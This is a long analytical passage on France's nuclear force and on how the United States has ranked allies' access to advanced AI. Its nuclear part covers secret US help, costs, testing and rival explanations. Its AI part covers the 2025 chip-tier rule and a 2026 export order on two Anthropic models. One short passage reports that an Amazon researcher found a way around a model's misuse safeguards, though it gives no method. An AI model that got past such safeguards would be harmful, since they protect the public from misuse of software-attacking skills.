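Meanwhile Sir William Cook, who had directed British hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s, had been talking at embassy parties to André Thoulouze, the French military attaché in London. Cook hinted that the French should look for something simpler. Thoulouze passed this to the CEA's information office, bypassing the main French intelligence services. Billaud and Journé describe the British contact as a timely confirmation that sped up the work, and place the decisive meeting on 19 September, two weeks after the one in Burgundy. The French therefore seem to have learned from Cook's hint which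 of their own ideas to pursue. This probably saved them time, since they were also preparing two unsuccessful designs, but Carayol's design was already due for a test in 1968.

Cook's motive is less clear. Britain had applied again to join the Common Market that May and had good reason to please de Gaulle. If Cook meant to please him, the attempt failed, because de Gaulle vetoed British entry for a second time in November.

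### Secret help under Nixon and Ford

The American refusal lasted only a few months after de Gaulle resigned in April 1969. In December the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles, according to a National Security Archive summary reproduced in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 26. maj 2011* (2011). In a February 1970 report, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Packard to Kissinger*, Packard identified Johnson's 1964 order as the main obstacle. Four days later President Richard Nixon met Pompidou in Washington, and the two tacitly agreed that nuclear cooperation was possible.

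American help began in 1971 and was modest. After a dispute inside the government, Nixon approved advice on nuclear safety, some computer exports and help in making existing French missiles more reliable, but not in developing new ones. In 1973 he added information on Soviet missile defences and on protecting missiles from nuclear explosions. The French wanted more, above all help with smaller warheads and submarine missiles for their next generation of weapons.

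American law still prevented officials from handing over weapon designs. Negative guidance was a way round this. French designers would describe their work, and the Americans would tell them if they were on the wrong track. In the summer of 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained it to the French defence minister, Robert Galley, by saying, "We can say, 'That's the wrong way.'"

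It is not clear when the French started to receive negative guidance. The political scientist Richard Ullman, who revealed the secret programme in 1989, said it began in 1973, but the documents show that missile help started earlier and suggest that guidance on warheads came later. In February 1975 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, still thought that talks on warheads raised legal problems. That August President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked President Gerald Ford for negative guidance on submarines and multiple warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. His designers were probably not yet getting it on those subjects, or he would have had little reason to ask.

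Nixon told Pompidou in June 1973 that an independent French force was in the American interest and that his help carried no "political price". But Kissinger wanted to make Galley "drool" for more, so that he could use the help in his European diplomacy. Early in 1974, after France had opposed American plans at an energy conference in Washington, the Pentagon slowed the programme. A year later Kissinger told Schlesinger that they should "dribble this out" to look generous while keeping control. Giscard complained in August 1975 that the missile talks were going very slowly, and Kissinger agreed that there had been "footdragging".

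Ford had widened the programme that June. *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* allowed help with the design, guidance and fuel of new French missiles, in particular the M-4, a submarine missile that would carry several warheads. It excluded anything that would help France aim each warhead at a different target.

The Pentagon was often keener than the White House to help France. It had accepted samples of French warhead components and materials for an underground test in Nevada without authority to test them. In September 1975 Lodal and Sonnenfeldt proposed testing the samples without telling the French. They admitted that an overenthusiastic official might pass on the result, since the French needed to hear only that the materials were acceptable. Kissinger initialled his approval and wrote "See me" beside it. At the same time he refused to let France buy a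 Control Data 7600 computer for weapons design, though he had earlier led the French to expect sympathy. In the spring of 1976 he changed his mind and asked Ford for an exception to the 1964 ban, which was still in force.

In *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* (WMD Junction), Tertrais accepts that this help may have broken the spirit of American law and at times the letter, but says that, as far as anyone knows, the United States never gave France a warhead design or anything else it could not have developed by itself. He also argues that France was still more independent than Britain technically, industrially and in its operations. He is right about Britain, which bought its missiles from the United States. The United States could slow down the next French missile but could not take away the ones France already had. French governments still had reason to hide the American help, because they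 were telling voters that France had built its force alone. France and the United States gave their cooperation a proper legal basis in 1985.

### What the force cost

In the autumn of 1960 the French government asked parliament to approve a nuclear force costing $1.3 billion (about 6.4 billion new francs) over five years, in the prices of the time, according to TIME. The money was meant to buy 50 bombers, a few missiles and a nuclear submarine. Members of the finance and defence committees objected that France would spend a great deal and still not equal the Americans or the Russians. Other critics feared that West Germany might get American missiles free through NATO and so have more money to compete with France in the Common Market. Debré made the bill a question of confidence, and it became law in December because his opponents lacked the votes to bring down his government.

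The first programme paid for only part of the force. A second law, for 1965 to 1970, included money to finish the uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley, and the new test centre in the Pacific. Building the silos on the Plateau d'Albion cost almost twice the original budget, and Pierrelatte cost three times as much as planned.

The uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte is the clearest example of an expense that France incurred because of its exclusion. The United States would not supply enriched uranium for French weapons, though it supplied Britain, so France built its own plant. Its four stages raised the share of uranium-235 from 2 per cent after the first to about 90 per cent after the last, and the whole plant was working by 1967. According to Pelopidas and Philippe, officials had told de Gaulle that France needed enriched uranium as well as plutonium for its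 weapons, and he found out in 1966 that this was not strictly true. The plant was still useful, since it also supplied fuel for submarine reactors and gave France experience that it later used in civil enrichment.

Nuclear weapons took roughly half of French spending on military equipment at their peak in the late 1960s, and about a third later. The effect on conventional forces is harder to measure, because nobody knows how much of the money a government without a bomb would have spent on them. The armed forces had worried from the start that the bomb would take money from weapons they needed, and in 1962 McNamara thought this was already happening. But the Algerian war ended that year, and France would have cut its army sharply with or without a bomb. The army did modernise slowly in the 1960s, and the nuclear programme was surely one reason.

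### Polynesia and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Once Algeria was independent, France needed somewhere else to test. Between 1966 and 1996 it carried out 193 nuclear tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia. Britain did not need a Pacific test site after 1962, because the United States let it use the Nevada site. Exclusion therefore contributed to the Polynesian tests, though it did not force France to continue testing in the atmosphere as late as 1974. French and American experts also held secret talks about moving the tests underground.

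Philippe and other researchers estimate that about 110,000 people in French Polynesia may have received radiation doses from the tests high enough to qualify for compensation. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over the tests in 1973. In July 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer and doing lasting damage to relations with New Zealand. The environmental group Greenpeace had planned to use the ship in a protest at Mururoa. When Chirac resumed testing in 1995 after a three-year pause, there were riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French goods abroad. France carried out its last test in January 1996, and in September it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests.

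France also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament. France could have signed and kept its force, since the treaty recognises as a nuclear power any country that had exploded a bomb before 1967. De Gaulle's government objected that the treaty confirmed the privileges of the existing powers without disarming them, but said France would behave as if it had signed.

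In the 1970s France agreed to sell Pakistan and South Korea plants for extracting plutonium, but abandoned both sales under American pressure. In 1975 some American officials wanted to make the sale of a Control Data computer to France depend on France tightening its export rules or signing the 1963 test ban. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought one computer was not enough to secure either. France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1992, five months after China, and was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to do so.

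## Did exclusion cause the French bomb?

French officers and officials often tell the history of the bomb as a series of lessons about allies. *The Role of French Nuclear Deterrence* (Vigilant, 2026), by a French air force general who ran the country's War College from 2020 to 2022, is typical. In his account, France's alliances failed to save it in 1940, the Americans kept it out of the wartime bomb project, and it learned from Suez that Washington could make allies act against their own interests. Kennedy then flatly refused nuclear cooperation in 1961, and France built its own force and left NATO's command.

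This account combines three separate claims: that exclusion made France decide to build a bomb, that it made France build the bomb alone, and that it led France to break with NATO in 1966. The evidence is mixed for the first claim, good for the second, and poor for the third.

### How French historians have told the story

Some scholars think French historians have been too close to the official version. In 1987 Western academics launched the Nuclear History Program, which brought together nearly 200 scholars from the United States, Britain, Germany and France. Maurice Vaïsse led its French group, GREPHAN. *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb* (Li, 2022) describes the group's work and the objections to it. Dominique Mongin, Vaïsse's doctoral student, wrote a history with Marcel Duval, an admiral who had witnessed the programme. They argued that successive governments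 had followed a remarkably continuous policy of returning France to the ranks of the great powers. According to Li, Cooper's 2022 doctoral dissertation argued that GREPHAN's research served to defend the official line and was sometimes biased as a result.

In *Unfit for purpose*, Pelopidas and Philippe call the usual account a "triumphalist narrative". They blame it on politicians and experts who celebrate the force, historians who study leaders' intentions without checking how well the weapons worked, and later scholars who repeat those historians' claims without reading French documents.

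These criticisms are stronger about the force itself than about its origins. Vigilant, for example, calls the Mirage IV bomber a "national industrial feat" and mentions that it could refuel in flight, but not that the tankers were American. By also leaving out Kennedy's 1962 offer of Polaris, he makes the 1961 refusal look final. On the origins of the bomb, though, the GREPHAN historians contradicted a heroic story by showing that the Fourth Republic had secretly done much of the work before de Gaulle returned. Vaïsse also gave Pelopidas and Philippe access to Duval's private papers, which they used against the official version.

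The story of self-reliance has also been useful outside France. After France and China established diplomatic relations in 1964, leaders of both countries treated independent nuclear development as something they shared. Li's study is part of a Chinese Academy of Sciences project on scientific self-reliance.

### What the dates show

The McMahon Act shut France out in 1946, but no French government took a step towards a weapon for several years. The choice of plutonium in 1951 looks like such a step, and Soutou suspects a military motive. Li thinks the reasons were civilian. Plutonium was the cheaper and more familiar route, and Gaillard wanted to protect the CEA's budget by showing that it could soon produce something industry could use. Francis Perrin, the CEA's scientific head, had opposed plutonium-producing reactors in July 1951 because they might be used for military purposes. Soutou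 may be right about Gaillard, but Perrin clearly had no hidden plan for a bomb.

When Mendès France called his ministers together in December 1954, he reportedly cited France's place among the powers and its advantage over West Germany. In Goldschmidt's account, he did not complain about American secrecy. Britain broke off the enrichment talks under American pressure six weeks later, so the clearest new act of exclusion in those years came after the meeting.

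French soldiers did worry about a different sort of exclusion, from real influence over the allies' common plans. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), a study of how alliances affect the spread of nuclear weapons, quotes the chief of the French general staff on NATO's new reliance on nuclear weapons. He believed only countries with their own nuclear arsenals would have that influence and keep some autonomy in defence. Bomb designs from Washington would have helped France build an arsenal sooner, but would not have removed this reason for wanting one.

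Exclusion did much more to make the programme national than to cause it. Before the war, Joliot-Curie's group had worked with the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo. After 1945 the United States took all the company's uranium, so the CEA had to look for its own. In December 1945 the natural history museum in Paris ran the first course for uranium prospectors, which trained fifty people. In July 1946 American intelligence officers thought that France's lack of uranium would prevent it from starting an atomic programme soon. By 1955 the CEA could announce that France was the most important uranium producer in Western Europe.

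The same thing happened with enrichment after the British talks failed, and with missiles. According to Pelopidas and Philippe, Guillaumat, de Gaulle's armed forces minister, kept seeking American help with a missile based on Polaris until January 1960, a month before the first French test. He then said it was time to recognise that "there will be no American help". If he was still seeking help that late, France had not set out to do everything alone. But de Gaulle shared responsibility with the United States for the programme's national form, because he ended the project with West Germany and Italy.

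The break with NATO owed less to exclusion. De Gaulle's objections to foreign command went well beyond nuclear weapons, and he began withdrawing the fleet before France had a bomb. In his memoirs, he recalled telling Eisenhower in 1959 that a France without world responsibilities would be unworthy of itself. He gave this as his reason both for wanting atomic weapons and for disapproving of NATO, which he said denied France a share in decisions and was confined to Europe. The memoirs came out more than ten years later, and his account may be tidier than the actual conversation. But if he did reason this way, the bomb and the break with NATO had a common cause, and both can be explained without American secrecy.

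### The rival explanations

Political scientists and historians have offered at least six other explanations for the French bomb. These imply different timings for France's move towards a weapon and different responses from de Gaulle to American offers.

| Explanation | When France should have moved | How de Gaulle should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the American guarantee | Once Soviet weapons threatened American cities | Accept anything France could fire on its own decision |
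| Rank and prestige | After a loss of status | Accept equality with Britain and refuse less |
| Fear of West Germany | When West Germany rearmed | Accept help for France alone and refuse to share with the Germans |
| Pressure from the CEA and the army | When the technology was ready, whoever governed | Accept, to save time and money |
| Leaders' ideas of the nation | When a strongly nationalist leader took office | Refuse help that brought dependence |
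| Alliance politics | When American protection looked unreliable | Accept if the United States offered firmer protection |

De Gaulle raised the doubt about the American guarantee with Eisenhower in 1959, asking whether future presidents would risk American cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free. The question was less pressing in December 1954, because the Soviet Union then had no missiles that could reach the United States. The doubt therefore better explains why the programme kept its supporters after 1957 than why it began. It is also hard to reconcile with France's refusal of Polaris, since Kennedy had said that the submarines could follow French orders alone in an emergency.

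Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, raises another difficulty. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway also faced the Soviet threat and relied on the same guarantee, but none built a bomb. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland did not either.

Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, try to answer this kind of objection with a more careful security theory. They argue that a state acquires a bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. A great power's ally is willing when it faces a serious threat and its protector does not reliably cover all its interests. It has the opportunity when no enemy can credibly threaten to destroy the programme first, either because the state is strong or because its protector would retaliate. A protector can stop a weak ally by threatening to abandon it, but can dissuade a strong one only by offering more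 protection.

Debs and Monteiro's argument fits France in two ways. France was fighting for interests in Indochina and North Africa that the United States did not fully share. American protection also made it very dangerous for the Soviet Union to bomb Marcoule, so France could build its own weapon in safety under an alliance its leaders distrusted. But the argument also implies that the reliability of American protection mattered most and that secrecy about bomb designs was a side issue. More reassurance did not satisfy de Gaulle, who answered Eisenhower's 1959 offers by asking for a worldwide veto. Debs and Monteiro could reply that an ally with such broad interests needs more support than usual, which may be true, but no American president could have provided that support.

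Lanoszka expects allies to become interested in nuclear weapons when the United States withdraws its troops or seems about to. This does not fit the French decision well, since no large American withdrawal from Europe came before December 1954. He gives more weight to NATO's new strategy and to French disappointment that Eisenhower did not use nuclear weapons in Indochina. His theory better explains why Washington could not stop France later. He thinks a protector's best source of leverage is the ally's dependence on its money and technology. The French economy grew about twice as fast as the British one between 1950 and 1973, and by 1965 France was putting pressure on the American currency by turning its surplus dollars into gold. De Gaulle was therefore able to resist American pressure, though this does not explain why he wanted to.

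Sagan's own explanation for the French bomb is prestige. He points out that the first French five-year atomic plan was meant to ensure that France would "still be an important country" in ten years. He also repeats a story in which de Gaulle thanked a strategist for sending him a book on nuclear doctrine but said the only important question was whether France would remain France. De Gaulle was confident during the crises over Berlin in 1958 and Cuba in 1962 that the Soviet Union would not attack Western Europe, which is odd if he wanted the bomb mainly to prevent an attack.

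The timing also fits this view, because Mendès France's meeting came only months after the defeat at Dien Bien Phu. De Gaulle's refusal of Polaris is harder for it to explain, since Kennedy was offering terms similar to Britain's. Sagan could say that a borrowed missile brings little prestige. But if de Gaulle had accepted, one could just as easily say that he wanted equality with Britain, so it is hard to know what would count against the theory. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a comparison of several countries, defends the older view against Sagan by arguing that security concerns themselves shape domestic politics and ideas about proper behaviour. That is plausible for France, whose leaders had learned in 1940 what a loss of power could mean.

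The timing fits fear of Germany better than any of the other motives. The meeting of 26 December 1954 took place while the Assembly was debating the agreements that would let West Germany rearm and join NATO. But three years later French ministers were discussing nuclear cooperation with the Germans, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to keep them from the bomb. De Gaulle's cancellation of the project is much more consistent with that motive.

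Historians also disagree about de Gaulle's attitude to Germany. Badalassi and Gloriant describe an older view, found in the work of Soutou and the American historian Marc Trachtenberg, that France was determined to preserve its superiority and the division of Germany. They think this view is unbalanced, and that archives opened since the 2000s show French leaders gave the Germans considerable support. In the autumn of 1961, for instance, Paris resisted a British and American suggestion to discuss West Germany's non-nuclear status with the Soviet Union. A government whose main aim was to prevent a German bomb would probably have welcomed those talks. In any case, fear of Germany gave de Gaulle no obvious reason to refuse missiles for France alone.

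Lawrence Scheinman's *Atomic Energy Policy in France under the Fourth Republic* (1965) gives much of the credit to a small group of administrators, officers and politicians who kept the programme going while governments changed. Sagan has a similar model, in which scientists and officials promote a weapon that serves their own interests, but he applies it to India and South Africa and cites Scheinman to support an explanation based on prestige. The model fits France before 1958 fairly well, because it shows how the work survived Faure's public opposition and Mollet's initial reluctance, which a theory about motives alone cannot easily explain. It fails after de Gaulle's return, because the people who had built the programme were the ones asking for American help.

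Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, looks instead at how individual leaders saw their country. He argues that the few leaders who definitely want nuclear weapons are "oppositional nationalists", who define their nation against a rival and believe it is at least the rival's equal. He counts Mendès France and de Gaulle among them, with Germany as the rival, and contrasts them with the pro-European politicians who dominated the Fourth Republic.

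Hymans's theory can explain why the question became pressing under Mendès France and why de Gaulle would not accept dependence, although that dependence was on the United States rather than Germany. It explains Gaillard less well, since he gave the order to prepare the test and his government took France into the Common Market. By 1958 a prime minister did not need to be a fervent nationalist to let the programme continue, because stopping it would have been harder.

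The best explanation combines several of these. The CEA and its military allies kept the option of a bomb open, while concern about France's rank and the German question persuaded enough ministers to fund it. De Gaulle's idea of France explains why he refused Polaris, which most of the other theories get wrong. Exclusion made the bomb more expensive and gave its supporters one good argument among several.

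### Allies that built a bomb and allies that did not

Britain wanted a bomb before the Americans shut it out. By 1941 a government committee had concluded that Britain could make one, and British scientists then joined the American project. In January 1947, a few months after the McMahon Act, Clement Attlee's government decided to build a British bomb. Lanoszka writes that Britain would have preferred to work with the United States, but also had its own reasons for wanting a bomb, including the memory of fighting alone in 1940 and the belief that a great power needed one. American secrecy therefore determined how Britain built its bomb more than whether it wanted one.

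Britain behaved very differently from France once it could get American help. By the early 1970s its nuclear force consisted of four submarines, each carrying 16 American missiles with British warheads. This dependence carried risks. According to Lanoszka, George Ball urged President Johnson to use Britain's financial weakness to make it give up the Polaris submarines, and Dean Rusk also thought Britain should cancel them. Johnson decided against it, partly because he wanted British help with defence elsewhere in the world. De Gaulle would probably have taken the episode as proof that he was right, but the British kept their submarines. *European Nuclear Nationalism* links the difference between the two countries to the stories each told about itself after the war, their views of NATO and the lessons they drew from Suez.

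American law denied West Germany and Italy weapons knowledge, and in June 1958 de Gaulle denied them the alternative of cooperating with France, but neither built a bomb. Lanoszka counts five of America's fourteen NATO allies as having at least considered nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only Britain and France acquired them. Outside NATO, Australia tried to buy tactical nuclear weapons from Britain between 1956 and 1963, then explored making its own, and gave up in the early 1970s mostly for domestic reasons.

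Exclusion was not sufficient to produce a bomb, since Norway and West Germany were also excluded and neither built one. Norway could rely on American protection and difficult terrain. West Germany was much more exposed, but it had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons and depended on American troops. Some scholars think American pressure kept it non-nuclear. In Badalassi and Gloriant's edited volume, Andreas Lutsch argues that German leaders had concluded for themselves that a programme without American approval would be dangerous, and Benedikt Schoenborn stresses Willy Brandt's belief that the Nazi past required Germany to renounce the bomb. West Germany and Italy also accepted American warheads for their forces under American custody, which gave them part of what France was refusing.

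It is much harder to tell whether exclusion was necessary. The ideal comparison would be an ally that received American weapon designs before it had its own bomb. No such ally exists, because the substantial progress test limited such help to countries that had already built weapons. The nearest case is wartime Britain, which wanted the bomb while it was an American partner. This suggests that a country with great-power ambitions might want one without being shut out first.

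### Would Britain's terms have kept France in?

If Congress had let Eisenhower give France the same agreement as Britain in July 1958, France would still have had a bomb, since Gaillard had already ordered preparations for the test. But with American enriched uranium, its force would have been cheaper, and it would probably have had a hydrogen bomb earlier.

De Gaulle might well have accepted American help on the terms Britain received in 1958. Unlike the Nassau terms, they did not require a country to assign its weapons to NATO, so he could have taken them without giving up control. He told Dulles that year that he had no objection in principle to American help. French officials evidently wanted it. Lanoszka reports that some of them were nervous about the project with West Germany and Italy because they expected American assistance and did not want to upset Washington. As late as 1961,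 according to Pelopidas and Philippe, the specifications for the Mirage IV required it to be able to carry the Mark 7, an American bomb that NATO used.

Accepting help would not necessarily have kept France in NATO's integrated command. Britain's terms did not include the share in decisions that de Gaulle demanded, and he could have taken the technology while still objecting to American commanders and bases. France did something like this in the 1970s, when it accepted secret help from Nixon and stayed outside the command. In 1966, however, a France dependent on American uranium and components would have risked losing them if it broke with NATO. That risk might have made de Gaulle more cautious or led him to look for other suppliers.

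A fuller offer in 1962 would have had less chance of success. If Kennedy had added warhead designs and a submarine reactor to the missiles but required France to assign the force to NATO, de Gaulle would almost certainly have refused, since he would not even explore the vaguer offers of 1963. If Kennedy had asked for nothing in return, de Gaulle would probably have taken the help and kept the force national. Congress was very unlikely to approve such a gift, and the gift would not have created a shared arrangement. France also had less need of a shared arrangement by then, because it had tested several bombs and had its first bombers on order.

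American officials may have exaggerated one risk of helping France. Rusk and Ball feared that such help would push West Germany towards a bomb, but Lutsch concludes that American aid to the French programme would not have decisively affected German policy. The United States could perhaps have been more generous with less harm than they feared.

The United States had its best chance to offer France nuclear help in the winter of 1957–58, before de Gaulle returned to power. Under Prime Minister Gaillard, France was ready to work with allies. Its wars in Indochina and Algeria had drained its financial reserves, which gave the United States influence over French policy that it no longer had in 1962. A French force that began with American materials and designs might have developed much as Britain's did. But Congress was already writing the law that would confine weapons help to Britain.

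## How has the United States ranked its allies in access to AI?

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, his administration sorted the world's countries into three tiers of access to advanced AI chips. France was in the first tier with Britain, while most members of NATO were in the second. President Donald Trump's administration dropped the scheme that May, two days before companies had to comply with it. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from two American AI models for up to eighteen days.

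### What the United States can withhold

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by feeding it vast amounts of data and adjusting the weights until its output improves. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable, takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. American companies design most of these chips, so the United States can limit how much compute, or processing power, other countries have.

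A foreign customer can use a finished model in two ways. The developer can hand over the weights, which lets the customer run the model on its own machines for as long as it likes. More often, the developer keeps the weights and the customer sends requests over the internet, so the developer can cut off access at any time. The 2025 rule restricted chips and weights, while the 2026 order also stopped foreigners from using the models over the internet.

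### The three tiers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the tiers in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and officials wanted to stop this and to standardise licensing. Licences for the United Arab Emirates had taken months of negotiation, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). The Emirati company G42 ended up selling its stakes in Chinese firms and removing its Huawei equipment.

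The eighteen allies and partners in the first tier were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The bureau said it chose them because their governments had taken measures to keep advanced technology from unauthorized users, and because their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States.

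| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | France, Britain and 16 others | Most of the world, including 17 EU members and 19 NATO members | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others |
| Advanced chips | No limit | About 50,000 per country up to the end of 2027, or 100,000 with an agreement | Almost none, as before |
| Weights of the most advanced closed models | Allowed, with security conditions in some cases | Normally refused, except to companies from the first tier | Refused |
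| Use of models over the internet | No new limit | No new limit | No new limit |

The bureau set the cap using a score called total processing performance rather than a number of chips. The score multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A country in the second tier could receive up to 790 million points from 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, scored about 15,800, so the cap came to roughly 50,000 of them. The same cap would have allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful.

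Purchases of up to 26.9 million points a year per customer, or about 1,700 chips, needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the typical buyers as universities, medical institutions and research organisations. A government could double its country's cap by bringing its export controls and technology security into line with American policy. A company that met strict security standards could apply for its own allowance, which started at about 40,000 chips per country in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027.

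The bureau set these company allowances so that countries in the second tier could develop good models but not train the best ones. It estimated how large a cluster of chips developers would need to train the most advanced models, then allowed a cluster about twelve months, "or one generation", behind that.

### What the first tier gave France

French companies could buy any number of chips if they certified that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the first tier, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. Once a buyer's orders reached about 16,000 chips, the exporter had to send the certificate to Washington.

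The rule also limited where the large cloud companies could put their data centres. A company from the first tier could get a general permission to build them almost anywhere, but it could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The White House described the aim as "keeping frontier training at home". France was free to buy chips, but the rule limited how much computing power American companies could build there.

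The rules on weights covered closed models, whose weights are not published, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. No existing model had reached that level, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Published weights were exempt because anyone could already download them. Closed models less capable than the best published model were also exempt, so the threshold would rise as open models improved.

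These rules could have applied to French models too. France had almost unlimited access to chips made with American technology, but if a French developer had used them to train a closed model above the threshold, the United States would have claimed control over exports of the weights. The developer could have kept the weights in France without a licence, but it would have needed one to send them to a Polish company in Warsaw, and the bureau would normally have refused.

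### The allies in the second tier

Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the second tier: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. All except Austria, Cyprus and Malta belong to NATO. Five NATO members outside the EU were also in this tier: Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey.

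The United States evidently did not rank countries by their standing in NATO. Portugal, Luxembourg and Iceland were founding members, but they ranked below neutral Ireland. Poland and Greece, now partners in Macron's forward deterrence, were also in the second tier. The bureau's two criteria concerned export controls and the AI industry, and it is unclear which one Portugal failed.

The European Commission objected on the day the Americans released the rule. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, because it cooperated closely with the United States on security and was an economic opportunity, "not a security risk". The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* complained that the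 rule could create "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and hold back the three countries' AI industries. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, thought that Poland and the Baltic states would feel slighted, "and bitterly so".

The single market argument was good because the exception for the first tier depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where it put the chips. A German company building a data centre in France could have used the exception, but a Polish company doing the same could not. EU law is supposed to prevent that kind of difference between member states.

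The Carnegie Endowment expected the rule to have a limited practical effect on most countries, since few had both the ambition and the ability to build major AI data centres. Estonia, for example, was unlikely to want 50,000 advanced chips by 2027. But investors might have preferred a country with no cap, and a government that had sent troops to fight beside the Americans could reasonably resent being ranked as less trustworthy than its neighbours.

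American chip and cloud companies disliked the rule too, and Oracle and Nvidia lobbied hard against it. Oracle called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Industry critics argued that countries in the second tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials replied that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone export many.

### Withdrawal

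On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The allies had made the same complaint about their status, though lobbying by American companies may have influenced the decision more.

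The bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a regulation to rescind it, followed by a replacement. More than a year later, on 7 August 2026, the government's online version of the regulations still included the exception for the first tier (eCFR, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*). The control on weights also remained, but the bureau was not enforcing it, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The caps on Poland and the others therefore never took effect, although a later administration might find it easier to revive a rule that is still in the code than to write a new one.

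The Trump administration has preferred to make arrangements with individual countries. In July 2026 it allowed UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, to receive advanced chips without a licence. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, a reprint of the regulation, also lists G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies operating in the UAE, including Microsoft and OpenAI, as eligible. The permission for the two Emirati companies expires in April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. The UAE has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, and the 2025 rule would have put it in the second tier. Its government now has roughly the access to chips that the rule would have given France.

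### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, a leading American AI company, had recently released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went only to selected users, because it was very good at finding flaws in software. This skill is useful for both repairing and attacking computer systems.

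On Friday 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require one company to get a licence for a particular item without first publishing a general rule. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relied on a 2018 law allowing temporary controls on emerging technologies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls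 against a particular frontier model.

The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if the technology never leaves the country.

The administration worried that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards. A researcher at Amazon had found a way to do so, and Amazon's chief executive told officials. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow weakness, and that other public models could do the same things without their safeguards being bypassed. Neither side published enough for an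 outsider to judge between the two accounts.

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. Americans therefore briefly lost access along with the foreigners the order was aimed at. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The 2026 order ranked no ally above another. A British official, a French engineer and a Chinese student all needed the same licence. The order was closer to the McMahon Act, which also made no exception for allies, than to the 1958 amendment. It also took away the use of models over the internet, even from first-tier countries, which the 2025 rule would have let even second-tier countries keep.

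Reddie doubts that existing law clearly gives the government this power. Export controls are designed for things that cross a border, but the weights of Anthropic's models stayed on servers in the United States while foreigners sent requests to them. If answering those requests counts as an export, the government can regulate almost any foreign use of an American model. Nobody tested the argument in court, because Anthropic complied and the government soon relented.

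### The release of the models

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to what his letter called "certain trusted partners". According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), these were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. A French citizen working for one of these companies could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the French government could not. This was the only stage at which the administration chose who could have the model, and it chose individual institutions and included no allied governments.

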